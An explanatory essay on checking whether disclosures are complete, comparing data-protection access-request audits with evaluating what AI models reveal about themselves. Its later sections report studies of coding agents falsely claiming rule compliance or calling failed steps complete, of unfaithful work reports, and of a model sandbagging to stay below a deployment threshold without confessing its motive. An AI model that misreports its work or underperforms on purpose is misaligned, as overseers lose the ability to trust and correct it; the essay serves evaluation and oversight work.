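# Verifying whether a system's disclosure of what it knows is complete

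## What a complete disclosure is and why it is hard to verify

People often have to rely on a system's own account of what it contains, as when a customer asks a company what data it has about her, or a safety tester asks an AI model what it can do. An account is complete if it contains everything the request covers, and correct if what it contains is true. Data protection researchers have tested the completeness of companies' replies for about a decade, mostly by sending legal requests and examining what came back. Only some of their methods should carry over to AI models. This is an inference from how the two kinds of system work, since the data audits were not about AI.

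Max Schrems, an Austrian law student on exchange at Santa Clara University in California, heard a Facebook representative lecture there. Afterwards he sent the company an access request, a legal demand to see the personal data an organisation holds on the person asking. *Shattering one-way mirrors* (Ausloos and Dewitte, 2018) recounts that Facebook sent him an enormous PDF, which included data he had erased. He complained to the Irish data protection authority, and his actions eventually led the EU's Court of Justice to strike down Safe Harbour, a decision that had allowed companies to move personal data to the United States.

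Suppose a journalist asks a chatbot, "What do you know about me?" The chatbot names only her employer, the city where she lives and her preference for short answers.

Schrems and the journalist can both go through the reply line by line. Schrems found the erased data this way, because they were in the file and he knew he had deleted them. But neither can tell from the reply whether anything is missing.

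### Why omissions are harder to see than errors

Let H be the set of items the system holds within the scope of the request, and let A be the set of items in its account. The account is correct if every item in A is true. It is complete if every item in H is also in A. The asker can see A but not H, which is what she asked the system to disclose.

She can refute correctness by checking the items in A until she finds a false one. A single item can also refute completeness, but it must be in H and not in A, so she won't find it in the reply. A person can therefore notice an omission only if they already have the missing item or some trace of it. If the journalist told the chatbot last month that she is allergic to penicillin, she knows to look for the allergy, but she has no reason to look for a fact that the system picked up elsewhere.

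Favourable results also show less about completeness than about correctness. A checker can establish that the account is correct by checking every item in A and finding them all true. But if the checker looks for fifty known items and finds them all, the account may still leave things out, unless those fifty are the whole of H.

Outsiders can check whether a disclosure is complete when the list of required items is public. Before sending any requests, the researchers in Ausloos and Dewitte's audit examined the privacy policies of the services they had chosen. They found that nearly all the policies appeared to lack some mandatory information, and that only 73 per cent clearly gave the name and contact details of the organisation responsible or its representative. They could check this without inside knowledge because EU law specifies what a policy must contain, whereas no law specifies what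 data a given company holds on a given person.

### Access requests and the law behind them

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main EU law on personal data, gives people the right to make an access request. A person may ask an organisation whether it processes data about them. If it does, the organisation must supply a copy and explain, among other things, why it uses the data, who receives them, where they came from and how long it expects to keep them. It normally has one month to reply. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives residents a similar "right to know", which lets them ask larger businesses for the specific pieces of personal information collected about them. Businesses usually have 45 days to reply.

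Access matters partly because other rights depend on it. A person can demand that a company erase their data without seeing it first, as Ausloos and Dewitte point out, but may then find it hard to tell whether the company has done so.

Both laws work on request. One early proposal for access, in the 1960s and 1970s, was a "right to a print-out", for people to automatically receive all their information at regular intervals. The early European laws mostly gave people only a right to be informed on request. The organisation runs the search and makes the first decision about what the request covers, while the person asking sees only the result.

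The same arrangement makes audits possible, since a researcher can file a request like anyone else. Ausloos and Dewitte had three master's students approach 66 online services between February and July 2017. For each service, the students signed up, used it enough to generate some data, sent an access request and followed up on the correspondence. They therefore knew of at least some data that each service ought to hold. The audit took place a year before the GDPR began to apply, so it measured compliance with the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced.

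A pending EU proposal could make such work harder. In November 2025 the European Commission unveiled the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other digital laws (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, 2026). According to *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026) by noyb, the privacy group Schrems later founded, the Commission wants to limit the right of access to "data protection purposes". An employer could then reject an employee's request for a record of hours worked as abusive if the employee wanted it for a pay dispute. An article on the legal site Mondaq calls the practical effect speculative. An organisation could still refuse a request only if it was "manifestly unfounded or excessive", and would have to show this, though only to a "reasonable level".

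The member states have moved towards a different test. In May 2026 the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft, tied refusal to an "abusive intention" that the organisation can demonstrate. One of its examples is a person who tries to provoke a refusal in order to demand compensation. The draft is not the position that the member states agreed on 21 October, which the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Parliament should settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations on a final text have to wait for that. The existing right of access therefore still applies unchanged in December 2026.

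*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed amendments to four past workplace cases. In one case, six Uber drivers had asked for their personal data and for information on how the company's matching, pricing and rating systems affected their work. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions. The study argues that under the amendments, workers might have to make more specific requests. This would put drivers at a disadvantage, because they cannot easily name a record without knowing that it exists.

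### Stores that someone can list, and weights

Some of what a system holds is in a store that an engineer can list in full, such as a company database, a chatbot's saved memory (the notes about a user that the software keeps between conversations), or the system prompt (instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's conversation). Anyone with access can print every entry and compare the printout with the account. This may be laborious if a company has scattered its data over dozens of databases, but H still exists as one or more lists.

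A language model's weights, by contrast, are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. If the training text included the journalist's articles, those articles slightly changed a great many of the numbers, which the model also uses to produce text on everything else. The weights contain no entry under her name, so facts about her appear only when someone runs the model on a particular input, and different wording may bring out other facts.

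It is also unclear how to count the items. A model that can output that she reports on the courts in Leeds can usually also output that she works in England, that she probably knows some lawyers, and so on with no obvious end. H therefore has no agreed size when the system's information is stored in weights, and the claim that an account contains all of H is hard to state precisely, let alone verify.

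Erasing information from a model is a separate task from listing it in a disclosure, but both start with finding it. In its May draft, the Council of the EU accepts that sensitive personal data may stay "memorised" in a model, and that erasing the data could require re-engineering the model or be technically impossible. In that case, the developer should at least keep the data out of the model's outputs. This leniency does not extend to sensitive data collected through users' prompts.

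A single reply can draw on both the weights and saved memory. The system may know the journalist's employer from its weights and her preference for short answers from saved memory, and the wording of the reply may not show which fact came from which source. If the operator gives her a printout of the saved memory, she can check the reply against it, but this won't reveal what the weights contain.

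### Three senses of "know"

To ask whether a model has disclosed everything it "knows" is to ask one of three questions, depending on the sense of the word.

- Information is encoded if someone can recover it from the model's internal states, for instance by training a small classifier on the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it processes a text.
- Information affects behaviour if the model's outputs would be different without it.
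- A model can state information if it produces the information in answer to a direct question.

The information a model states, the information that affects its output, and the information a classifier can recover from it may differ. Suppose someone asks a chatbot where a journalist works, and it answers that it has no information. The same person then asks for an invented news story under her byline, and the chatbot repeatedly sets it in a Leeds courtroom, which it does not do for other names. Her place of work affects the output, yet the chatbot does not state it. A model can also state information without using it, as when it recites a rule from its instructions and then produces text that breaks the rule. And a classifier may recover information that does not affect any output, so a successful recovery does not by itself show that the model uses that information.

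An organisation's records divide in much the same way. A driver's rating may sit unused in an archive or help decide which rides the driver gets, and in either case the reply to an access request may or may not include it. The Uber drivers wanted to understand the systems that made or influenced decisions about them. For an AI evaluator, too, the most worrying information is probably whatever affects the model's behaviour but is missing from its disclosure. Information that is encoded but unused does little harm, although a new prompt or further training could bring it into use.

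### Five causes of an omission

An item that the asker expected may be absent from an account for at least five reasons.

| Cause | In the reply to an access request | In the answer of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| The system lacks the item | The company deleted the record or never collected it | Neither the training text nor any connected store contained the fact |
| The system cannot find it | Staff search by email address, but the record of a support call sits under a phone number | The fact comes out only after a cue that the question does not contain |
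| The reply answers a narrower request | Staff take "my data" to mean the profile the customer typed in, and leave out what the company inferred | The answer covers saved memory and nothing else |
| The system withholds it | Staff have the record in front of them and leave it out | The model states the fact in other settings but not in this one |
| Someone has trained or instructed the system to deny it | A template has staff reply that the company holds nothing further | A system prompt or earlier training leads the model to answer that it has no such information |

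If the system lacks the item, the account has no gap and the asker's expectation was wrong. The table includes this case because an outside observer cannot distinguish it from the other four.

Withholding is sometimes proper. The GDPR allows an organisation to hold back data where a copy would harm other people's rights, and a model that declines to output a stranger's home address may be working as its developer intended. Withholding also includes less innocent conduct, such as sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test of its abilities. In a denial, somebody has arranged the omission in advance, and the asker receives a false statement, such as "We hold nothing further", rather than silence. The asker still needs the missing item to prove that statement false.

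An evaluator has to tell these causes apart because they need different remedies. A second search under the phone number fixes a failed search, and a clearer question fixes a narrow reading. Neither helps much when a company is withholding records or when a model's training makes it deny the fact however clearly it is asked. For the company, the remedy is more likely to be a regulator's order. The cause also affects how much to trust the rest of the account. A misfiled support call is little evidence about the other records, but a company that knowingly left out one embarrassing record may well have left out others.

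The evidence suggests that companies handle requests poorly for more than one reason. Ausloos and Dewitte blame a lack of awareness, organisation, motivation and harmonisation, and several services said or implied that they almost never receive such requests. Much of this looks like inexperience, but that explanation is less convincing for the largest firms. Over half of the requests that noyb analysed drew incomplete replies, and many of the requests went to big technology companies with automated tools for answering them. TikTok, AliExpress and WeChat still had not answered in full after repeated follow-ups, which is hard to blame on unfamiliarity with the procedure. noyb brings legal complaints against these companies and drew the sample from its own cases, so the proportions may not hold for companies in general.

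To separate the causes, an evaluator needs evidence from outside the account, and the kind of evidence available depends on the evaluator's access. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. The evaluator rewords the question, supplies cues or changes the setting, and sees whether the missing item appears. White-box methods also read or alter the model's internal states, so they may show that information is encoded even when no question has brought it out. A person who sends a company an access request has roughly black-box access to it, while a regulator who inspects its servers is closer to having white-box access.

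Testing whether any of these methods finds real omissions is hard for the same reason that omissions are hard to see. Researchers get around this by training test models, also called model organisms, to hide something the researchers have chosen, such as a secret word.

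## Setting the scope and wording the request

Whether an item is missing from an account depends on what the request covered. The public library in The Hague answered one access request with a screenshot of a single tab in its customer system, which showed the borrower's contact details, date of birth and bank account number. Other tabs might have held payments or the title of every book the person had borrowed. Mahieu, Asghari and van Eeten (2018), in *Collectively exercising the right of access*, followed up, and the library replied that it kept no borrowing history or profiles. If so, the screenshot was complete, but nobody could have known that from the screenshot alone.

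An evaluator can avoid some of this doubt by writing down, before asking, what a complete answer would have to contain.

### Deciding what counts

The evaluator has to choose which kinds of item count, and "all personal data" can be read in different ways. Amsterdam's Schiphol airport tracked phones over Wi-Fi using each phone's MAC address, a unique device identifier. The Dutch data protection authority considers a MAC address personal data even after an organisation has scrambled it, but Schiphol maintained that it could not trace its tracking data back to an individual. A person who wants such records should therefore name them in the request rather than rely on the organisation's view of what is personal. The same applies to inferred data, such as a shop's guess at a customer's income.

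The level of detail matters too. Happy Socks, an online retailer, emailed a participant that it had data such as his name and home address but did not include them, so he could not check them for mistakes. Dutch law at the time required a "full summary", which organisations could read as a list of categories. The Dutch authority said a reply must reproduce the data in full, and the courts agreed.

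The timing of a request also affects the answer. Schiphol deletes luggage and boarding-pass data a few days after a flight, so it may correctly tell someone who asks a month later that it has none. A request that also asks what the airport routinely collects and deletes would reveal these deletions.

Mahieu and colleagues studied only organisations, but an evaluator probably faces the same choices with an AI model. The table gives a vague and a scoped request for each of four common subjects. The "context" is the text a model processes to answer, including the system prompt.

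| Subject | Vague request | Scoped request |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about a user | "What do you know about me?" | "List every saved note about me in its exact wording. Separately, list anything you have inferred about my age, health or income." |
| Contents of the context | "What are your instructions?" | "List every instruction and document that came before this message, and quote each instruction in full." |
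| Actions in a task | "How did it go?" | "From the first instruction until now, list every file you changed, every command that failed and every rule you read but did not follow." |
| Abilities | "Are you good at chemistry?" | "Without tools, can you solve first-year university chemistry problems at least nine times in ten?" |

A test could refute an answer to the scoped question about chemistry. A request about the context may fail because agent software often shortens long conversations. In the office simulations in *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), the software had the model replace earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary. After that, a model can no longer quote everything it received, so the evaluator needs the software's log.

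### What 106 access requests brought back

In a study by Mahieu and colleagues, two authors and five volunteers sent 106 access requests, 65 to public bodies and 41 to private ones. Most of the letters followed a template adapted from the Dutch authority's own, with four sub-questions: what data the organisation processed, for what purpose, with whom it had shared the data and where it had got them. If an organisation didn't answer within the legal limit of four weeks, the participants sent a reminder, then a second one two weeks later.

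About 80 per cent of the requests eventually received an answer, but only 22 per cent of the replies covered every sub-question, and 10 per cent were specific about both the data and the recipients. Some 61 per cent contained data or at least categories of data, but 32 per cent explained how the organisation had obtained them. These requests fell under the Dutch law that preceded the GDPR, and the participants chose the organisations themselves, so the rates may not hold today. The template is still worth copying, because a person who asks four separate questions can easily see which of them a reply has skipped.

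In a study by Mahieu and colleagues, participants modified 16 of their requests to ask for particular data, and only three got a reply that addressed those data. Schiphol airport received five requests, including one that asked for all data about a specific recent flight and another that gave a phone's MAC address and asked for Wi-Fi tracking data. It sent four of the five people the same letter, which stated that its databases held no personal data relating to them. An earlier Dutch study had rated Schiphol's reply rather highly, partly because it pointed to other organisations at the airport that might hold data. Mahieu and colleagues could tell that it was a standard letter only because they had several copies (a later section covers comparing repeated answers).

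Follow-ups did much better. Nearly all of the 13 that participants sent got an individual reply that addressed the question. When one asked how Schiphol could handle luggage and boarding passes without holding any personal data, the airport explained that it deletes the data after a few days.

The UWV, the Dutch agency that administers employee insurance, first told a participant that it did not use any of her personal data. She replied that, according to the agency's website, it processed data on the work and income history of every employee in the Netherlands. The agency then sent her many pages from one of its systems, including detailed income data. Of five other people who had sent requests to branches of the UWV, two received the same denial and three received no reply, even after reminders.

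The comparison between 16 modified requests and 13 follow-ups is observational. Participants probably wrote follow-ups where they had something to point to, and often to organisations that had already shown they would reply. Persistence also failed at least once, with Ziggo, a cable company that had still not answered a second, more specific request after nine months. Even so, the difference is large, and a plausible reason is that staff can answer any first letter with a template but can't adequately answer someone who has just shown that the template is wrong by sending it again.

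The evaluator should ask broadly first and then follow up with evidence. A broad request leads the organisation to commit itself to a statement, such as "we hold nothing", which the evidence can then contradict. The first request should leave out the items she already knows about, because once she has named an item, she can't use it to test whether the organisation would have disclosed it unprompted. She should also record the first answer before sending the second request. A broad request can still be precise, like the scoped examples in the table, if it names kinds of item rather than specific items.

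### Access requests to language-model developers

Several people have tried the same procedure on OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In April 2024 noyb filed a complaint with the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identified, with his confirmation, as Max Schrems. ChatGPT had given a false date of birth for him. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it could not correct the date, and did not disclose what data had led to it or where those data came from. According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, OpenAI sent a further reply in June 2024, which "still seems to be not complete". The complaint has since moved to the Irish regulator, and noyb still listed it as pending in late 2025. The Irish regulator also leads on a second complaint, about accuracy rather than access, which noyb filed in Norway after ChatGPT falsely said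 a user had murdered two of his children.

In June 2023 a Dutch complainant asked OpenAI for a copy of all personal data it had used to train any model. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes the response and the outcome. OpenAI supplied a copy of the personal data it held and explained that its training data was not indexed by person. It could search for a verified identifier such as an email address, and had found no instance of the complainant's. But it acknowledged that such a search could not find everything the training data included about a person. The complainant had written that they were still dissatisfied. After OpenAI's explanation, the regulator asked whether they accepted the outcome, received no reply, and closed the case as amicably resolved. Since OpenAI had said that its search was incomplete, the closure is not evidence of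 a complete answer.

Canadian regulators investigating GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found that OpenAI's account data exports did not always include everything the company held about a user, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). OpenAI gave access to training data only where it could verify that an item related to the person asking. Someone with a common name might learn only whether that name appeared in the data. The regulators accepted that this was technically difficult, but found that a company collecting so much personal information had to do more. According to The Canadian Press (2026), OpenAI agreed to make its exports easier to understand within six months, and to explain better how users can challenge their completeness.

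These cases suggest splitting a request to a developer into three parts, covering account data, training data and model weights. The person can reasonably expect a full copy of their account data, which is stored in ordinary databases. The developer can search the training text but has not sorted it by person, so the request should include every identifier worth searching for, such as email addresses, telephone numbers and old usernames. The developer has no list of what the weights contain about the person. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that its models do not store copies of the information they learned from.

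A developer could still question the model on the person's behalf. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that developers run structured prompts or invite people to propose their own. The reply would have to explain that complete extraction is not feasible, and that the answers are approximate and some may be invented. *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) also pointed out that prompting cannot guarantee a full list of the information the model holds about the person.

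### General and specific questions to a model

Coding agents are AI models that edit files and run commands with little supervision. They normally report on their work without being told what the report must cover. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much these reports omit. The researchers used the full records of 37 programming tasks to generate 4,799 questions, such as which test scripts the agent had written and what each one did. Agents scored 93.6 per cent when asked these questions directly. A second model scored 52.0 per cent when it saw only the agents' reports and 92.7 per cent when it saw the full record.

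So specific questions worked far better on these agents than they had on the Dutch organisations. But Xu and colleagues derived the questions from the full record, which a supervisor would not usually have read. In one task the agent had found that, on some sites, changing a password could cause a server error instead of logging the user out. Its progress reports did not convey this, so someone who had read only those would have had no reason to ask about passwords. A supervisor can still ask the same questions after every task, such as what failed, what the agent worked around and which risks remain.

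She should also ask for details. Two human annotators judged that more than half of the missing information was about things the reports mentioned too briefly to be useful. Adding another bare mention did not help the second model answer, but adding the underlying evidence raised its score by about 19 percentage points.

The scope of the question can determine whether a report counts as complete. Lee and colleagues gave 12 models office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule, and a separate model classified the final reports on 178 violations. Sixty reports falsely claimed compliance, 67 disclosed the violation, two omitted it, and the other 49 described the action without calling it a violation. Those 49 would be complete if the evaluator had asked for a list of actions, but not if she had asked for a list of broken rules. Reports of success are also weak evidence on their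 own. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) found that agents working on long programming projects reported 52 per cent of the steps they failed as complete, without naming any failing check or missing requirement.

Following up with evidence can work on agents too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reported having repaired a database. The user restarted the server, saw the same errors and told the agent, which then found that its new routine had been discarding every command. The study doesn't show how often such challenges succeed, because the challenged reports it collected include only cases where the agent conceded. In a separate sample of 435 reports, 37 per cent contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

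A model asked a pointed question may "disclose" something that does not exist, a risk that is probably much smaller with a records office. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model, falsely confessed to four traits it had not been trained to have, in 17.5 to 20 per cent of the questions about them. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5 per cent. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no hidden trait produced a detailed confession whose specifics came largely from the question. An evaluator should therefore ask the same kind of question about something she knows to be absent. If the model often says yes to that as well, its other confessions are weak evidence.

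Indirect wording may help a little. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with what they did. Answers to direct questions barely correlated with behaviour (0.04) and understated harmful behaviour. Asking the model to choose between two situations raised the correlation to 0.22, which is still weak. Asking about AI assistants in general removed most of the understatement, which suggests that the useful part of the answers was general knowledge about assistants, with little specific to the particular model.

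### Confessions

Developers can also train a model to give a structured account of its own failings. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, the confession, after its main answer. The confession lists every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

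A separate reward model (a model that scores outputs during training) grades the confession on whether it lists all the objectives, assesses them accurately and covers the uncertainties. This score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model being graded loses no reward by reporting that it cheated. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence even when the count was wrong, then confessed that it had not met the requirement.

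OpenAI reports an average false-negative rate of 4.4 per cent across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. This is the probability that the model both broke an instruction and failed to confess it. An evaluator interested in completeness needs a different figure, the share of violations that the model failed to confess. If the model had misbehaved in 20 per cent of all runs, that share would be 22 per cent. OpenAI attributes almost all the misses to confusion, as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake.

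In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty is the easier way for a model to earn the reward. They point out that a model that has cheated on a test can simply show how, and that a grader can check one admitted fault more easily than it can search a whole answer for faults. This seems right for admissions, but when a confession reports no faults, the grader still has to search the whole answer. The training signal is therefore probably weakest where the confession leaves something out.

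Barak and colleagues also tested a newer version of the training. They gave a judge model a definition of the misbehaviour in each test, and it sorted the confessions into five groups, depending on whether they reported the behaviour as a failure to meet an objective, mentioned it elsewhere, expressed uncertainty about it, did not mention it, or denied it. After training, more confessions about real misbehaviour fell into the first group, except in the sandbagging test. In most of the apparent misses there, the model reported that it had submitted wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below a score that would have prevented its deployment. Such a confession is incomplete if the evaluator's scope includes motives. Barak and colleagues accept this limit of the fixed format, and that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about "but not to questions we did not know to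 ask for".

OpenAI's method trains the same weights that produce the main answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains the honest reporter as an adapter, a small set of extra weights switched on only for the report, so this training cannot change how the model normally behaves.

When training does not reward disclosure, how often a model admits its failures can vary widely from one training run to the next. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles with the same procedure, rewarding only correct solutions. The resulting models solved between 34 and 49 per cent of the puzzles, but the share of failures they acknowledged ranged from 26 to 90 per cent. An evaluator should therefore measure how often each new version of a model reports its failures, even if it performs as well as the previous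 version.

Feng and colleagues also looked at what prompts a model to report a failure. Telling the model that a checker had found its answer wrong did not make reporting more consistent across runs, while supplying the first few words of a report had a larger effect. This result comes from a small model with a particular response format and may not hold for larger ones. It suggests that evidence of a failure, which worked so well on the UWV, may not be enough on its own with a model. The evaluator could present the evidence with a heading for the model to complete, such as "Rules I did not follow".

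## Recognising partial answers

None of the 66 online services in the audit by Ausloos and Dewitte gave a complete answer to the first request. In 87 per cent of cases, the students making the requests had to take a further step, such as sending a reminder, before they got any reaction. When the audit ended after five months, 74 per cent of the services had replied in some form, and the students considered 67 per cent of the replies insufficient. To judge this, they compared each reply with the details they had entered at registration, and used browser add-ons to see which outside trackers were active on the site and might have received their data.

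Most first replies did not explain why some information was missing. The students therefore had to argue that a reply was incomplete with little or no evidence of what it had left out. Ausloos and Dewitte find this very problematic, because the right of access is meant to let people find out what a company holds.

Many partial answers do take a familiar form, though, and the form often suggests a likely cause and a way to check.

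### Replies that contain no data

The most common evasion is silence. For *How do app vendors respond to subject access requests?* (2020), Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann posed as ordinary users of 225 mobile apps popular in Germany and sent the vendors access requests in three rounds between 2015 and 2019. In each round, 19 to 26 per cent of the vendors were unreachable or did not reply. Data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, may be worse. *Let My Data Go* (2026) cites a study in which researchers wrote to every registered broker and more than 40 per cent did not respond.

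A vendor that doesn't reply may have left the request unread, or may have read it and ignored it. Help Net Security's *The state of GDPR compliance in the mobile app space* describes how Kröger and colleagues distinguished the two. Under a new false identity, they wrote to the vendors that had ignored the first or third request and offered to promote their apps on a blog or YouTube channel. Of these vendors, 31 per cent replied after the first round and 22 per cent after the third, many within hours, so somebody was evidently reading those mailboxes. The test is less informative about the vendors that ignored both messages, since they may have had no staff to answer email or may have taken the offer for spam.

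Some organisations reply by pointing to their privacy policy. The videoconferencing company Zoom answered one request with general information about deletion, marketing emails and the rights of Californians, and directed the user to their profile page for the data. Such a reply suggests that nobody has searched for the person's records. The policy is still useful because it lists the kinds of data the company says it collects. The requester can ask for her own data in each category, much as the UWV claimant did using the agency's website.

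A reply may also describe categories of data without giving the data. *Obtaining personal data and asking for erasure* (Herrmann and Lindemann, 2016) tested 150 apps and found that some vendors described what they typically store without looking up the user's record. It classed these replies as incomplete, along with pointers to a policy. If the same reply would be true of any other customer, it probably contains none of the asker's data.

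Herrmann and Lindemann followed unsatisfactory replies with a more formal email that cited German data protection law and threatened to notify the regulator. Satisfactory answers rose from 22 to 43 per cent, and incomplete ones fell from 29 to 12 per cent. Every follow-up email included the threat, so the study cannot separate the effect of the threat from that of asking twice.

Other organisations ask the person to specify what she wants. The operator of a popular search engine asked one of Ausloos and Dewitte's students to help locate the student's personal data. This can be reasonable, and the GDPR lets an organisation that holds a great deal of data on someone ask which data the request concerns. But it also shifts the work of finding the data to someone who knows less than the organisation does about where they are. She can supply identifiers, such as old email addresses, without narrowing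 her request. She can also ask for a list of the systems that might hold her data and choose from it.

A form letter is harder for one person to recognise, because it may look like a reply to her. Schiphol's was recognised only by comparing it with the letters other people had received. An auditor can arrange this comparison in advance. The German consumer federation vzbv (2023) sent several providers of period-tracking apps three covert requests each, worded differently and in the names of different users. The product-testing foundation Stiftung Warentest later sent each provider a similar request openly. If all four replies are identical, the provider is probably not responding to what each person asked.

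### Flat denials

A reply that the organisation holds nothing may be true, false, or true only of what staff searched. *Why IP-based Subject Access Requests Are Denied?* (2021) describes requests to websites in which the researchers identified themselves by their IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. Thirty websites replied that they had no matching data, but ten of these had privacy policies that mentioned processing IP addresses. Four of the ten belonged to data protection authorities, which have little reason to hide a visitor's IP address from the visitor, so in those cases a failed search seems more likely than concealment. A privacy policy can therefore cast doubt on a denial without proving that the organisation still has the record.

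Two companies in *The Unwanted Sharing Economy* (2018), a study of online tracking, demanded a signed affidavit and a photocopy of the researcher's identity document before saying that they stored no data.

Herrmann and Lindemann had stronger evidence than a policy because they recorded what each app sent to its vendor. They installed their own security certificate on a test phone, which let them read the encrypted traffic. They counted a reply as satisfactory if it contained the values they had seen the app send. If they had seen it send nothing, the vendor had to say so. If a vendor denied receiving an address, they could contradict it with a recording of the app sending it.

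Lindemann and Herrmann were also two of the three researchers in the later app study, which found deceptive or misleading statements in 7 to 13 per cent of responses. This range includes statements that misled the user for any reason, so it is not a rate of lying. Recorded traffic can show that a vendor received data, but not that the vendor kept it. To call a denial a lie, an evaluator would also need evidence of what the employee who made it knew.

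### Files with something missing

A disclosed file may cover only a recent period. A Rotterdam resident, Mr Rijkeboer, asked the city who had received his data over the previous two years. The city told him about only one year, because Dutch rules required it to delete such records after a year. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice held that this one-year limit did not strike a fair balance, unless longer storage would be an excessive burden. An evaluator can compare the earliest entry in each file with the date the account was opened. If there is a gap, she should ask whether the older data were deleted or left out of the export.

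Platforms respond to access requests by generating files called data download packages. In a survey cited in *Setting the Course but Forgetting to Steer* (2026), 86 per cent of researchers who had used these packages had concerns about their reliability. One concern was whether a package included all relevant data for the stated period.

Other files are incomplete in practice because nobody can open or understand them. For *Needle in the Haystack* (2023), Pöhn, Mörsdorf and Hommel requested data from 27 websites and apps between September 2022 and March 2023. Reddit's download link expired before the stated date. Reddit then refused a second request because it came within a month of the first, and its link for a third expired immediately. One download from Microsoft was empty. Twitter's export included a user-friendly page that opened in the browser, but Twitter mentioned only in a text file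 stored among the program files that the page might not show everything. Twitter said the raw files contained all the data. An evaluator should therefore save a file as soon as it arrives, open every part of it and search the raw text for something she knows should be there.

Pöhn and colleagues could also check for particular omissions because they had logged what they did on each site. AliExpress left out saved products and search history, and Instagram left out comments and likes. The users had created these items themselves, and *SoK* (2023), a review of research on data rights, notes that exports often lack even information that people supplied. A missing item is not always a failure of disclosure. The WhatsApp export contained no messages, but WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them.

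An export occasionally contains evidence that it is incomplete. Yahoo's had folders numbered 1 and 4 out of four for personalised advertising, but no 2 or 3. Breaks in numbering, references to absent attachments and totals that do not match the entries are worth looking for, since checking for them requires no outside record.

The most drastic response to an access request is to delete the account. A student of Ausloos and Dewitte asked one platform only for access, but it replied that it had deleted the account and now held nothing except the email in its support system. Deletion may come from a misunderstanding, as several services mistook access requests for erasure requests, but it also removes the data that would have shown whether the earlier replies were complete. In the study by Kröger and colleagues, 27 per cent of user accounts vanished, mostly without a proper explanation of what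 this meant for the data.

An evaluator should therefore save whatever she can see in the account before she sends the request. She can then test a claimed deletion by trying to log in, reset the password or register again with the same details. Herrmann and Lindemann did this with 56 app accounts and revived five that were supposedly deleted. Continued marketing is another sign that a company has kept data. The German retailer Otto deactivated a test account used by Pöhn and colleagues before they sent their request, but kept sending advertisements, so it must still have had the email address.

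### Avoidance or incompetence

Pöhn and colleagues grouped the obstacles they met into ten patterns. Half of them affect a person who is still trying to make the request:

- The site hides the information on how to ask.
- It moves the request page without updating its instructions.
- Different services of one company have different procedures.
- Links to the request page are broken or missing.
- The site demands too much proof of identity, or none.

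Two problems can arise when the file is ready. The user gets no visible notification, or a technical barrier keeps them from downloading it. On Twitch, the researchers could not solve a bot-blocking test within the time allowed. Three other problems affect the answer itself: it is missing or inadequate, it includes material unrelated to the user, such as fonts and icons, or it hides some of the data.

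The researchers call these dark patterns, meaning interface designs that mislead or obstruct users, but accept that there may be no ill intent. In a larger study, *Access Your Data... If You Can*, Löbel, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how to submit a request on 166 popular websites and recorded 238 dark patterns on 113 of them. They suspect that some services obstruct requests on purpose, but say it is often impossible to tell an intentional obstacle from a programming error or a design with some other justification.

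Some evidence suggests that organisations deliberately avoid answering requests. Some vendors ignored a legal request but quickly answered an offer of free publicity, which shows that they could read and answer email. One platform in Ausloos and Dewitte's audit explained its delay by saying "I can't manage to motivate the developers". Another wrote that it had incorporated in the United States because of this type of legislation.

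Other evidence suggests carelessness rather than a wish to withhold, because a company determined to keep data from its customers is unlikely to send it to strangers. Herrmann and Lindemann also wrote to 120 websites from an address that did not belong to the account holder, and about 20 per cent would have disclosed the holder's personal data. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Computer Scientists on Undercover Mission* reports that in the later app study, about three-quarters of the vendors did not check who was asking, and one sent the researchers sensitive data about somebody else. Manual processing probably explains some of the carelessness. Pöhn and colleagues waited an average of 374 hours for answers to emailed requests, compared with 70 hours where a site had a built-in function.

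Automated disclosures can also be incomplete. Ausloos and Dewitte found that the few "download my data" tools in their sample left out a good deal. Unlike a clerk, who may forget a different item each time, an export tool that omits search history will omit it for every user until somebody changes the program.

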